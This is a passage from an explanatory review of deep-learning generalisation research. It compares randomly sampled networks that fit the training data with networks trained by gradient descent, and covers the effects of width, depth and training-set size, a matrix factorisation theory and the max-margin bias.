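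The two groups also disagreed about width. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's outputs by the sizes of its weight matrices, compared networks whose loss was then similar, and concluded that widening a network improves random fits. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how fast the outputs change with the input, the trend reversed. They therefore relied on average test accuracy, which needs no such correction. Widening the networks improved generalisation under SGD, but hardly changed the generalisation of random fits or the probability that a random network fitted the data. Adding layers made random fits generalise worse, and networks trained by SGD generalised either worse or about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

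All of this evidence comes from very small training sets. A random labelling matches 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion, so guessing soon becomes impractical. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 examples for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

### Sampling with more data

Methods from statistical physics can find parameters that fit the training data when random guessing would never find them. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used one of these methods on a small network that separates points on a spiral. Among networks with zero training error, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with depth.

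Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to larger networks and several kinds of task in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as their energy, then used molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common networks generally performed at least as well on test data as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it faded once the network was 1,000 units wide.

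Typical networks may also differ from trained ones in ways that test accuracy does not show. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) made networks that had learned modular arithmetic memorise new, noisy data. High-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%. If this holds more widely, gradient descent does not always produce the kind of network that fills most of the volume, even when both kinds generalise perfectly.

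### Counting networks by training and test accuracy

Pakman and colleagues suspected that Peleg and Hein and Yang, Zhang and colleagues disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. To test this, they counted networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Each weight is either +1 or −1, so volume is simply a number of weight settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The Wang–Landau random walk estimates it as follows:

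1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair of accuracies.
2. Flip a few weights, typically three to nine, and compute both accuracies of the new network.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which is about 2.72 at first.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue, until f is almost exactly 1.

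Step 3 stops the walk from spending all its time among the most common networks. If one pair has a thousand times as many settings as another, the walk accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the rare pair to the common one, but accepts every proposed move back. This offsets the larger number of routes into the common pair.

Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of test accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest took 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues made the calculation feasible by counting only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a window about ten percentage points wide. They placed each window by trial and error around the most common accuracy, so they would have missed another large group of networks far outside it.

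The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The first figure in each pair is the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training image, and it is close to that of random guessing. The second is the average for full-batch gradient descent.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
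| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent shrinks from 30 points with 30 images to 14 points with 600. The typical test accuracies of random fits also become more alike as data are added. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow.

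The trend is less clear than the headline figures suggest. All twelve gaps (counting SGD as well as full-batch gradient descent) shrink between 30 and 300 images, but four widen between 300 and 600. Gaps in accuracy also tend to shrink as all methods approach 100%. If we compare errors instead, the base network's random fits on MNIST make 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Measured by this ratio, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent grows for all three networks on MNIST and shrinks for all three on Fashion MNIST.

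The amount of data also does not fully explain the earlier disagreement. At 600 images, random fits are still worse than gradient descent in all six rows, whereas Yang, Zhang and colleagues found typical networks that matched or beat SGD with training sets of 40 to about 2,500 examples. Forty examples may constrain a simple task more than 600 images constrain an image classifier, so training sets for different tasks cannot be compared by size alone. The networks differ too, since the weights in Pakman and colleagues' networks can take only two values.

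### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

The experiments disagree about width and depth, and it is hard to vary either without changing something else. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, therefore studied a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* of low rank, meaning that it is a sum of a few simple patterns, from n measurements. Each measurement is a known weighted sum of the entries of W*. The model represents its guess as a product of d weight matrices of width k,

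W = W_d · σ(W_{d−1} · … σ(W₁)),

where σ is an activation function applied to each entry. In their experiments, W* is a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, with 15 measurements. Since it has 25 entries, the measurements leave ten directions undetermined. But a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one has only nine free numbers, so a learner that prefers low rank can recover it.

The theorem on width covers activations that satisfy σ(−a) = −σ(a), including linear ones and tanh. As the width k grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than chance: the probability that a random network generalises becomes the same whether or not we require it to fit the measurements to within a fixed tolerance. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. Width has this effect because each entry of W is a sum over many hidden units, so in a very wide network the entries behave like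 independent Gaussian numbers. The measurements then constrain W in some directions without giving any information about the others.

An earlier theorem, which Alexander and colleagues restate, shows that with two linear layers and suitable measurements, gradient descent from very small weights recovers the matrix almost exactly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Together with the theorem on guess-and-check, this gives what they believe is the first proven case in which guess-and-check generalises worse than gradient descent.

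A simplified calculation shows why gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions. From small starting weights, the part of a two-layer product that matches a pattern of strength s grows roughly as e^(st), where t is training time. If two patterns have strengths 1 and 0.1, the weights for the weak pattern have only doubled by the time those for the strong one have grown 1,000-fold. Training therefore reaches solutions with few patterns first, and stops there if they fit the data.

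Their theorem on depth supports the opposite conclusion. For linear activations, a rank-one target of length 1, suitable measurements and normalised Gaussian weights, the probability that a network found by guess-and-check fails to generalise is at most a constant divided by the depth d. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, so it is close to rank one even before any data are used. If each layer stretched the leading direction 1.5 times as much as the second, the ratio after 20 layers would be more than 3,000. This simplicity bias suits the rank-one target, so gradient descent is no longer needed to generalise.

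Alexander and colleagues' experiments agree with both theorems. Guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well throughout, though somewhat less well with an activation the theory does not cover. The theorems have limited bearing on practical networks, because their constants are unspecified and ReLU, the activation used in most of the other experiments, does not satisfy the symmetry condition. The width theorem also keeps the tolerance on the training loss fixed as width grows, so it does not settle whether guess-and-check would do well at each width with a stricter tolerance.

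### How gradient descent chooses between fits

In classification, the best-understood bias of gradient descent is towards large margins. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the largest margin, even though the loss has no explicit margin term.

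The preference comes from the shape of the loss. Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary with score z, its contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−z). If two examples have scores of 1 and 2, the closer one contributes two or three times as much. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and when they have grown tenfold the scores are 10 and 20. The closer example now contributes about 22,000 times as much, so training turns the boundary away from the nearest examples, and the rest have almost no effect. The distance to the final direction shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

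Lyu and Li later extended part of the result to ReLU networks without biases, where training approaches a solution that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the largest margin. Peleg and Hein's experiments fit this account. By their measure, SGD found networks with larger margins than random guessing did, and both this difference and SGD's advantage in test accuracy grew with width. The large starting weights that worsened SGD's performance also led to small margins.

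A large margin can help even if the optimiser uses no information about which functions are likely. Suppose a line through the origin separates points in a plane, and the training data allow any angle within a 60° range. The maximum-margin line lies in the middle of the range. If the true angle is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and test points are spread evenly in all directions, the middle line misclassifies 8.3% of them on average, compared with 11.1% for a line chosen at random from the range. The middle line does better because it is never more than 30° from the true line.

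Some of gradient descent's advantage over random guessing may come from avoiding the errors of a single random draw. In the linear regression model, the average of all random fits is exactly the smallest solution, which is the one gradient descent finds. One could test this in neural networks by taking a vote across many randomly found networks on each image. If the vote were about as accurate as SGD, the architecture would already favour the right functions, and SGD's advantage would come only from avoiding those errors.

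In wide matrix factorisations, averaging the random fits cannot recover the missing part of the matrix, because the average predicts zero in every direction that the measurements leave undetermined. Gradient descent recovers the missing part because it builds up the strongest patterns first, a bias that the random weights of a wide model lack.

Gradient descent's step size η also makes it favour flatter solutions, because the stability limit 2/η excludes those that are too sharp. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes recent research connecting instabilities in training with flatter solutions. Choosing batches at random seems less essential. Peleg and Hein note that Geiping and colleagues showed in 2022 that full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularisation can perform about as well as SGD. Gradients are not always necessary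 either, since Huang and colleagues, working on CIFAR-10, and Chiang and colleagues both found networks that generalise with gradient-free methods. But pattern search and similar methods still improve a network through small changes from a starting point, so they may share some of gradient descent's preferences. Guess-and-check is a cleaner comparison because it does not improve networks step by step.
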